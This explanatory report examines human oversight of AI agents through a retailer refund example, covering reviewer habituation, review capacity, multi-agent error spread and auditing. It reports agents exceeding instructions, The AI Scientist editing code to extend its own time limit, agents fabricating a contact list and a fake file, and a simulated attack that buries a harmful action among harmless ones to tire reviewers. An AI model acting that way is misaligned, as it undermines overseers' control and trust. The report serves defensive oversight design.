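Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for changes in how people review code written by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They used pull requests (proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of a project) from public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The analysis covers 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests.

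The researchers sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten equal groups. The table compares the first group with the last. Approval rates are low partly because a reviewer can also comment without approving or requesting changes.

| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
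| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The shift for individual reviewers was smaller. When Yu, Jia and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. Averaging over halves hides the extremes, and the pooled groups give more weight to the 52 people who did 50 or more reviews each. The paper also reports change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but its figures for the ten groups imply about 9% and 7%.

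Better code could explain much of this, as all four of the main agents received updates that year. The changes did not get smaller. Approvals of agent-written changes rose, while approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That difference makes a general drift towards leniency unlikely, and it is what one would expect if the agents had improved.

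The best evidence against this explanation is that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the date did. If better agents were the whole cause, the date should have been the better predictor. But the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews in the data, and reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some reviewers may also have learned to give their agents clearer instructions, in which case the code they reviewed would have improved with their experience.

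Yu, Jia and colleagues interpret the shorter comments as a sign of habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after repeated good experiences. But code with fewer faults also gives reviewers less to comment on, which weakens this evidence. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that time was probably waiting, and the study did not measure how long reviewers spent reading. Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Their study therefore shows that reviewers approved more and wrote less, but not that more faults got through.

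### What reviewers caught when the right answer was known

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before acting. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

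Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so adding their approval would have raised detection to 89.6%.

These results come from a company explaining why it had made the automated check its default. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who did not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

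In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may pay more attention to plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Experienced users rely less on approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is partly convincing, but users interrupted most often to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or excessive (17%). The data do not show how many harmful actions these users caught.

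People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of everyday tasks. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. Allowing some of the others may not have been a mistake, since a person might welcome $12 travel insurance that she had not requested.

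A second group began by setting general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about under these rules. Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, which weakens the comparison. All the groups reported a strong sense of control, so supervisors' confidence is poor evidence that their reviews work.

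### The capacity of the refund team

The $200 limit alone would send about 600 claims a month to supervisors. Suppose suspected fraud, hardship claims and other holds raise the total to 1,500, or 15% of the retailer's 10,000 monthly claims. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take 150 hours a month.

That is roughly one full-time job if the supervisor does nothing else. If meetings, breaks and calls to customers leave her 100 hours for reviews, the retailer needs one and a half supervisors, plus cover for holidays. If claims double after Christmas, the same team has to halve the time it spends on each claim or leave half the claims waiting.

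The retailer also needs to know how many wrong refunds those hours of review would stop. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 refunds are wrong and 120 of them are among the escalated claims. Supervisors who detect 60% of those 120 would stop 72, or about one for every two hours of review. With the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 16, or fewer than one for every nine hours. The 80 wrong refunds that aren't escalated never reach a supervisor, so the retailer can find them only by sampling paid claims afterwards.

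### When more escalation makes a system less safe

Escalating more claims would bring some of those 80 to a supervisor but leave her less time and attention for the others. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents, labelling 83 as needing approval or a block. A guard scored each action's risk, and any action above a chosen score went to a reviewer.

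The reviewer was a formula, and no person took part:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

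| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if all were escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when only some actions are escalated, because the last actions added to the queue are those the guard rates least risky, and reviewing each one uses up attention. If a tired reviewer still has ten dangerous actions ahead, one more review lowers her chance of catching each by two percentage points, so she catches 0.2 fewer on average. The extra action is therefore worth escalating only if it has more than a 20% chance of being dangerous.

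The peak follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan says, so 64% and 72% are not targets for a real team. The formula doesn't let reviewers recover after a break. It also assumes they are perfect at the start, but Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early in their sessions. Their rate later fell to 5%, which fits the assumption that detection falls with load.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions missed the harmful action 40% of the time when it followed 50 harmless ones. A policy that escalated 26% caught it every time at that point, but began to fail after about 100 harmless actions. The retailer therefore has reason to add reviewers or slow payments when odd but harmless claims suddenly rise.

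### What review costs

At $40 an hour, the refund team's 150 hours cost $6,000 a month. If the model calls cost 20 cents a claim, or $2,000 a month, review makes up 75% of the costs that vary with use.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives a similar figure for banking. It puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable running costs of a customer-service AI agent, and model usage at 20–25%. An executive of the database company MongoDB cites the oversight figure as a McKinsey finding in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, but McKinsey's article names no bank, sample or method, so the figure is best treated as a consultancy's estimate. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10–20% of cases when a bank uses agents to sign up customers.

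The percentage excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. If the price of the retailer's model calls halved, review would rise from 75% to 86% of variable costs, even with supervisors doing the same work for the same pay. A high share does not show there is too much review. In McKinsey's illustrative case of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30 even with human oversight included.

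### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Turan's simulation supports, in principle, sending people fewer cases, but Yan's study suggests that fewer requests alone do not make people more careful. If the retailer leaves exact checks to software, it also has to give supervisors more time for the claims that still need judgement.

Seeded test cases are the most direct way to find out whether review works. The retailer adds invented claims with known faults to the queue, blocks any payment on them, and counts how many of them the supervisors stop. Anthropic's experiment was a one-off version of this. If supervisors stop 18 of 30 seeded claims, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. If they stop 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%. As with the tests of the $200 rule, the set also needs valid claims, including unusual ones.

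Seeded claims can make detection rates look higher than they are if their faults are easier to spot than real ones or if supervisors learn to recognise which claims are seeded. Basing the claims on past mistakes that got through review reduces the first problem, but the results still cover only the kinds of mistake the retailer thought to include.

Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer, but they did not test the idea. Such runs are common when most claims are sound. If a supervisor correctly refuses 3% of claims, any given 50 decisions in a row have a 22% chance of all being approvals. A run may be a reason to seed more test claims, but it does not show that the supervisor has stopped reading.

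More context helps if it makes a claim quicker to check. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error also halves the share of work in which an error gets through. Showing the order history and earlier refunds beside the claim could speed up the check. The agent's explanation is a less reliable aid. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance. The retailer could show supervisors the evidence and reveal the agent's proposal only after they record a decision. If this takes too long for every claim, the retailer could do it only for the largest ones.

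None of these studies tested what happens when reviewers gain more authority to refuse. The experiment with 2,784 people indirectly supports giving them that authority, because it suggests that refusing should take no more effort than approving. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written report, reviewers will probably approve more of the doubtful claims.

Supervisors also need more options than approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an Amazon service that lets a person change the details of an action before it runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing the whole approach. A refunds supervisor might cut a $340 payment to $240, or refuse any refund on a claim that looks fraudulent. If she could refuse only the $340 payment, the agent could then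 propose $199, which needs no approval.

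## How oversight needs change when agents are combined

A supervisor who cuts a refund from $340 to $240 bases that decision on a record that other agents wrote. If the first agent misread the customer's message, then the amount, the category and the proposed payment can all be consistent and still be wrong. Testing each agent separately will not reveal this problem, because each test starts from a correct input.

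### How errors add up

Suppose each of the three refund agents handles 98% of claims correctly when its input is right, their errors are independent, and no agent corrects another's mistake. Together they handle 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, of claims correctly. That leaves about 588 errors in 10,000 claims, compared with the 200 a manager might expect after seeing three test reports of 98%.

If a check corrects 70% of the first agent's errors before the record reaches the next agent, the first agent's effective error rate drops from 2% to 0.6%. The overall error rate falls to 1 − 0.994 × 0.98², or about 454 claims in 10,000. Most of the remaining errors come from the two later agents, whose work this check doesn't cover.

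*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a related limit for agents that work on separate parts of a task. If their errors are independent, n agents together fail at most n times as often as one. The refund pipeline fails 2.94 times as often as one agent, which is close to that limit.

Real errors are often correlated, which can raise or lower the number of wrong claims. If all three agents fail on the same claims, such as those with unreadable receipts, only 200 claims go wrong. Correlation is harmful when one agent checks another, because a checking agent that uses the same model as the first may misread the same receipts. If it therefore corrects only 20% of the errors, the pipeline gets about 550 claims wrong, not many fewer than with no check. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time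 when both were wrong.

### When a mistake becomes a fact

The assumption that later agents don't correct earlier mistakes seems fairly realistic. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting, where later stages produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

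A mistake can also spread through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

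Using agents from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. A record of where each piece of information came from might have helped. The retailer could mark every field in a claim record as copied from the customer's message, read from the payment database or inferred by an agent. A supervisor who sees that "item arrived broken" is an inference would then know to check the photograph.

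### What gets lost between agents

The largest collection of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They defined 14 types of failure by studying 150 traces closely, then applied these types to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. An earlier version covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

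The 14 types fall into three groups, each of which could occur in the refund pipeline:

| Group | Example in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|
| Faults in the system's design | The first agent's instructions do not say whether to include the delivery charge |
| Misalignment between agents | The customer mentions a replacement that is already on its way, but the first agent leaves this out of the record |
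| Faults in verification | No agent compares the proposed payment with what the customer asked for |

Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents. Agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, drifted away from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning. Because this figure is a share of failures, the retailer cannot use it to estimate how often its own pipeline will fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the labels in the larger collection came from a language model. Cemri and colleagues tried better role descriptions and orchestration, but these were not enough to solve the problem.

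Required form fields catch an omission only if somebody thought to include a field for the missing fact. If the claim form has no field for replacements, a complete form can still lead to a double payment.

A check can also be missed because each team building an agent assumes that another team's agent does it. The team behind the classifier may assume that the first agent has confirmed who placed the order, while the payment team assumes that the classifier has. Each agent then passes its own tests even though nobody has confirmed the customer's identity.

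Permissions can fail in much the same way. For example, an agent that is not allowed to issue refunds asks one that is, and the second agent treats the request as already approved. Security specialists call this a confused deputy failure. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at each sensitive action and giving each agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated to it. For other checks, a simple remedy is to list each one with a single named owner and a test case that fails if the check is missing.

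### Whether the arrangement of agents matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. The study tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, and gave each arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The last column of the table is calculated from the average success rates.

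| Arrangement | Average success | "Error amplification" in traces | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Separate agents whose outputs are joined | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| An orchestrator with subagents | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| An orchestrator, with subagents that also talk to one another | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

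The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text in the traces. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong results, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3 times. In their statistical model, amplification did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other factors.

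The type of task mattered more than how the agents were arranged. With an orchestrator, average success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research different aspects of a company in parallel. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, success fell from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%, depending on the arrangement.

Refund claims also go through dependent steps. However, none of these arrangements is a fixed sequence of specialised stages, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration. The retailer should therefore test its pipeline against a single agent with the same tools. If the single agent does as well, the retailer can remove handoffs and will no longer have to check them.

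### More agents, the same supervisors

In their August 2026 analysis, Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation has to oversee the whole system because its failures cannot always be attributed to individual agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the report that preceded it, attributes this to interaction between agents, which can make existing failures more or less common and create failures that no agent has on its own.

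The term oversight saturation describes what happens when agents produce more activity than people can examine. The problem grows with the number of agents, even if the amount of business does not. If each of the three refund agents escalates 5% of claims, supervisors receive 1,500 requests a month. A fourth agent with the same rule would add 500 more, some of them about claims that a supervisor has already seen. It makes sense to combine all the questions about one claim into a single request.

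To prevent saturation, Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking measures such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each decision and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the agents set the pace and people spend less time on each case.

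Even with enough time, a reviewer may be unable to follow what happened because the reasoning is spread over several agents' logs. One way to test this is to give supervisors some finished claims and ask them to reconstruct what each agent did, why, and where somebody could have intervened. If an experienced supervisor needs 40 minutes to do this, a six-minute review cannot depend on such a reconstruction.

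The ability to stop a pipeline also needs testing. Shutting down an orchestrator does not necessarily stop the subagents it started, so the shutdown signal has to reach all of them. Other tests can introduce faults at the handoffs. The retailer might change $40 to $140 in a test record and see which agent, program or person detects the error, or make the order database unavailable and check whether payments stop.

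These precautions are sensible, but Reid and colleagues did not measure how much any of them reduces harm, and they leave the choice of controls to each organisation.

### Agents from several organisations

A retailer can own every agent in its pipeline and still not fully control the system. If a customer uses an AI browser to write a refund claim, the process now includes an agent that the retailer does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may overlook this when they design a service for human customers.

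Shared forms solve less of the communication problem when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a courier's agent reports a parcel as "delivered" when it reaches a collection point, but the retailer's refund agent takes the word to mean that the customer has it. Both records are complete and correctly formatted, but the retailer wrongly rejects a claim for a missing parcel. The companies have to agree on what "delivered" means as well as on the field that contains it.

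It may also be unclear what counts as a correct result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the same act can serve one party faithfully and fail another. A customer's agent that argues for a full refund on a scratched blender may be doing its job well, so the retailer cannot rely on it for an impartial account of the damage.

Mistakes are harder to undo once another organisation has acted on them. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can no longer cancel the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

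Having a person approve the purchase immediately before the commitment would prevent this, as long as they check it against the current limit. The marketplace could also require both agents to state the terms in a standard form, and add a clearance period during which either company can cancel. The delay reduces the benefit of automation, so it suits large purchases better than small ones.

There may also be no one who can see the whole pattern. If one fraudster's agent sends small claims to 50 retailers, each retailer sees only a few ordinary requests. Only shared monitoring would reveal the fraud, and the companies have to agree in advance on what data to provide. They also need to agree to share data to trace a failure to one agent, since each company holds only its own logs. When an agent deals with strangers on the open internet and no agreement exists, Reid and colleagues advise treating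 every counterparty as potentially hostile.

### Whether one agent can review another

Adding a reviewing agent seems like an easy way to reduce supervisors' workload. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested what happens when such a reviewer can change decisions. The task was to choose one of seven policy options. The right choice was the option that imposed the lowest total loss on everyone, among those that satisfied a fixed limit protecting one party.

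The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each reviewed 96 correct proposals, 96 that broke the limit and 96 that respected it but were not the best option. When the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

Ali then applied a stricter rule to the same reviews. Code accepted a reviewer's replacement only if the reviewer had shown, with figures that matched the task data, that the original proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. The rule kept every correct proposal, and the reviewers replaced as many violating proposals with the best option as before.

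The strict rule also blocks useful changes to proposals that already respect the limit. This did little harm on the policy task but much more on a second task about choosing public projects. On that second task, the share of such proposals that ended up as the best option was 51 percentage points lower for Qwen and 87.5 points lower for Mistral than when every recommendation took effect.

In a further test, the reviewer could explicitly keep a proposal, replace it or escalate it.

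| Reviewer | Correct proposals it spoiled | Violations it brought within the limit | Cases it escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 0 of 144 |
| Mistral | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 0 of 144 |

Given the same instructions, Qwen left most proposals unchanged, while Mistral replaced almost all of them. The last column may matter most for human oversight, because a reviewing agent that never escalates gives people no chance to help. The tests used compressed models on artificial puzzles, and stronger models might do better. When an agent also wrote the proposals, the same model filled both roles. Even so, the retailer should test any reviewer on correct work as well as on mistakes, and check that it escalates when it should.

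As with wrongly refused refunds, a low rate of mistakes on correct work can outweigh the benefit of fixing errors. Suppose a reviewing agent fixes 70% of the first refund agent's 200 errors but spoils 5% of its 9,800 correct records. It fixes 140 records and spoils 490. At this rate of fixing errors, the reviewer does more good than harm only if it spoils fewer than about 1.4% of correct records.

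If the reviewer could only hold claims, those 490 new errors would become unnecessary holds. Supervisors would spend 63 hours a month checking these and the 140 useful holds, at six minutes each. The retailer could use code to resolve the disagreements that can be checked exactly and send only the rest to a person.

### Where to put the human checkpoints

Some systems place the checkpoint wherever an agent is unsure. In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) tried this on 112 chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm. A first agent judged whether each reply was safe. Unclear cases went to agents that specialised in risk or law, and to a person only if those agents could not settle them.

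Compared with a single agent, this cut human reviews from an average of 17.2 per run to between 0.2 and 4.2. Accuracy rose from 69.8% to 84–88%, but that measure seems to count cases sent to people as errors. Wrongly labelled replies fell only from about 15 to 12 or 13. Unsafe replies that the system labelled safe rose from 0.2 to between 0.6 and 1.0 per run, a difference that could be due to chance. Escalating cases when an agent is uncertain is useful, but it misses the mistakes an agent makes confidently.

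Fixed checkpoints do not have this weakness. The table extends the earlier calculation, on the assumption that errors are independent and a check corrects 70% of the errors it can detect.

| Position of the check | Checks per 10,000 claims | Claims that still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 588 |
| After the first agent | 10,000 | 454 |
| After every agent | 30,000 | 179 |
| Before payment, using only the agents' record | 10,000 | 316 |
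| Before payment, using the customer's message and order history | 10,000 | 176 |

One check before payment can catch as many errors as three checks at the handoffs, because it covers the mistakes of all three agents. But the reviewer needs the original evidence, because she cannot tell from the agents' record alone that a $140 claim began as a $40 one. The comparison is also biased towards the single check, since finding 70% of all errors in one review would take longer than checking one agent's work.

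If the retailer can staff only one human checkpoint, it should therefore come immediately before an action that is hard to undo. In the refund pipeline, this is usually the payment. But if the classifier can lock a customer's account on suspicion of fraud, that step needs its own human approval, even if it comes early in the pipeline. None of the studies above compared these checkpoint positions using human reviewers, so this recommendation is based on the calculation and on the difficulty of reversing a payment.

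Software is better suited than people to checking most handoffs, where it can check every record for missing fields, impossible amounts and orders that belong to someone else. A person should check a handoff if tests show that most errors start there and code cannot detect them, as with photographs of damage.

A final review can still find mistakes that every earlier check missed, especially if it covers a random sample that includes claims nobody held for review. The reviewer should read the agents' record last, because a mistake that all the agents accepted will look correct there.

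## Auditing agents, policies and training data

An audit checks the retailer's controls as well as its results against the stated criteria, because refunds can be correct for a month even when the controls don't work. For example, supervisors might approve every claim without reading it while the agents happen to make few mistakes.

### How an audit differs from testing and monitoring

Testing before release shows how one version of an agent behaves on prepared cases. Monitoring shows what agents are doing while a supervisor can still stop them. An audit establishes whether, over a past period, the approved version was the one in use, the checks ran and the outcomes followed the rules. Its evidence includes test reports and monitoring alerts. For example, an auditor might pick ten alerts and find out what staff did about each one.

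Audits also differ in where they start. An outcome audit takes a sample of finished claims and decides them again. A control audit follows one safeguard, such as supervisor approval, over several months. An incident audit reconstructs a single failure, such as a double refund. A good result in one audit does not imply a good result in another, since a system can have perfect approval records and still issue many wrong refunds.

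### Three questions about a control

Financial auditors check whether a control is well designed, whether the organisation put it in place and whether it operated throughout the audit period. The US Government Accountability Office similarly organises its standards for federal agencies around designing, implementing and operating controls (*Strengthening Accountability in the Federal Government*, 2025).

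An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, applies the three questions to a sentence found in many AI policies and contracts: "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." The sentence may be true, but it doesn't specify who reviews the output, what they see, how much time they have or whether they can reject it without penalty. The retailer's version might be "a person reviews the output".

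| Question | Evidence the auditor needs | A finding that would count against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | The written rule, the review screen, and the supervisors' training and powers | The screen shows the agents' summary but not the customer's message |
| Did the retailer put it in place? | One $340 claim followed from start to finish, and the payment system's settings | The money goes out as soon as the claim enters the queue |
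| Did it operate? | A sample of held claims from the whole period, and results on seeded claims | One supervisor approved 200 claims in the last hour before a holiday |

In a walkthrough, an auditor follows one claim from start to finish. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness* notes that a walkthrough helps an auditor assess a control's design and implementation but does not prove that the control worked throughout the period. For example, a claim from March cannot show what supervisors did in December, when the queue was twice as long.

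The person who performs the control matters too. In a 2006 standard, the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, told auditors to check that this person had the necessary authority and qualifications. By that test, an approval from an untrained supervisor would count against the control even if she gave it on time.

Mondaq's article lists eight things to check in an AI control: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The trigger is easy to overlook. If the policy engine holds only transactions marked as refunds, a $340 goodwill payment that needed approval never reaches a supervisor, and the approval records won't show that it was missed. The auditor therefore has to search all payments, not just the approvals, for ones that needed approval.

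A control can also stop working after the retailer puts it in place. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. The retailer should keep its limits where agents cannot change them, and the auditor should compare the live settings with the approved ones on several dates.

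### What a trace must hold

To check whether the controls operated on a particular refund, an auditor needs a trace that lets her reconstruct the decision without relying on anyone's memory. Each entry should include the claim number and the time.

| What the trace records | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The prompt version, with any saved notes that the harness added | Whether the agent had the approved instructions |
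| The base model, adapter and settings | Whether someone had approved that version for release |
| The policy version and the result of each rule | Whether the engine applied the limit in force that day |
| The message, photographs and other inputs each agent received | Whether the evidence was poor or the agent misread it |
| Each tool call, with its arguments, result and any error | Whether the agent looked up the right order, and what the database returned |
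| Each handoff, as sent and as received | Where $40 became $140 |
| Each escalation and the reason for it | Whether the claim should have reached a person earlier |
| The reviewer's identity, what her screen showed, her decision and her reasons | Whether she could have seen the mistake |
| The payment and any later reversal | Whether the money matched the decision |

Many logs record what agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this omission hinders the diagnosis of failures. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed agent runs with the inputs and outputs of every step, the tool logs and a description of the system. An AI agent that searched these records identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, but in only 17% when the researchers removed the inputs and the system description. They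 also examined an older collection of 184 failures that left out the inputs, and judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of them.

To make the TraceElephant records, researchers used software between the agents and their models to copy each request and response, so they did not have to modify the agents. The retailer could do the same in its harness, but it would also have to record the engine's decisions and the supervisor's review, which TraceElephant's format does not cover. The retailer's traces would contain customers' messages and photographs, so it would have to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

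The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this record. Passi and Singh warn that explanations written after the fact can be inaccurate, incomplete or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. If a supervisor saw an explanation before approving a refund, the trace should include it because it may have influenced her, although it does not prove why the agent acted as it did.

### Auditing agents in a biology laboratory

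Passi and Singh's fieldwork, published by the research institute Data & Society, shows how much auditing depends on reading the steps an agent took. Biologists and computer scientists at the laboratory they studied test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out routine research tasks. They set repeatable tasks, run the agents under fixed conditions, and examine the outputs, traces and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. This kind of review revealed that one agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

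Another of the laboratory's tasks shows how a careful check of the result can still miss a fault. The agent has to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. It calculates the leg's speed, smooths the signal and applies a cut-off, but only for periods when the fly is walking. The speeds and the walking periods come from separate files. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs without an error, and the graph looks plausible.

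A refund pipeline could make the same mistake with the numbered items in an order. The agent might refund the price of a kettle when the customer had returned a toaster. An auditor who asked only whether the record looked reasonable would pass it, because the amount would be a real price from the right order. To catch the mistake, she would have to compare the item in the payment record with the item in the customer's message.

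Even a complete log may not explain important decisions. Passi and Singh found that users often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint, or why the other agents accepted one agent's answer as final. The information is also scattered across plans, tool calls and memory. Their report describes cases from a small number of settings in detail and does not count how often such problems occur. Still, it gives good reason to try an audit on a few claims before the system goes live, while the retailer can still change what it logs.

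### Auditing a prompt, a trained model and a policy

To audit a prompt, the auditor needs the approved text, the history of changes, who approved each change, and the test results from before and after it. She also needs the harness's log of the text the agent received. Software can compare the approved text with the log for all 10,000 claims in a month and list any that ran on an unapproved version. She has to read traces to find out whether the agent followed the prompt. Rerunning an old claim is weak evidence, because the agent may take a different path the second time.

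Records should link a fine-tuned model's live adapter to its training run, its data set and the person who signed off the release. The auditor should confirm that no test claims were also in the training set, and that the team chose its release criteria before it saw the scores. She should also have someone outside the team relabel a sample of training examples without seeing the original labels. Statistics such as kappa can measure how well the two sets of labels agree, but they cannot detect a mistake that both labellers made.

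The errors an auditor can find depend on where she starts. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, treats the existence of recorded items and the completeness of the record as separate matters. An auditor can find invented or altered training examples by tracing the examples back to the original claims. To find honest claims that a filter wrongly removed, she has to start with the original claims and look for them in the training set. Similarly, she can find refunds paid without a valid claim by starting from payments, and claims that the agents dropped by starting from customers' messages.

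A policy engine is the easiest of the three to check by repetition, because the same inputs should always give the same decision. The auditor can rerun a month of logged actions through the rule version in force at the time and compare the results with the original decisions. This requires the order and refund records as they stood at each decision, since a later refund would change the result. She should also match every payment to an engine decision that allowed it, because a payment without a match means that something bypassed the engine.

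None of this shows that the rule itself was right, so the auditor also needs the written policy, the test cases and a sample of allowed payments.

### AudAgent: checking agents against a privacy policy

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) automates part of this work for privacy policies. Four language models each read a company's policy and extract the types of data it covers and the conditions for collecting, using, sharing and keeping them. AudAgent accepts a data type only if at least three of the models find it. While an agent runs, a local program looks for personal data in the agent's messages and tool calls. AudAgent matches this data to the policy's broader terms, so that "email address" counts as "contact information", and checks whether the policy permits that use. It can show violations on a screen or block them.

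AudAgent is a monitor, as the term is used here, because it works while the agent runs, although its log could serve as audit evidence. In tests with three agents, it added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds per task, plus a start-up time of under four seconds.

In one test, a user asked agents built on models from four companies to search the web for his US Social Security number and to save it to a file. All four refused to put the number into a tool labelled as a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents used it without warning the user. The DeepSeek agent warned him and asked for confirmation. Only the GPT-4o agent refused, but it refused to use the number with any tool, which some users would find unhelpful if they only wanted to save it.

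None of the four companies' privacy policies explicitly protected Social Security numbers, so the researchers added their own rule, which blocked the disclosures. An audit is limited by its criteria, so if the retailer's policy does not mention customers' bank details, its auditor should report that gap even if the agents broke no written rule.

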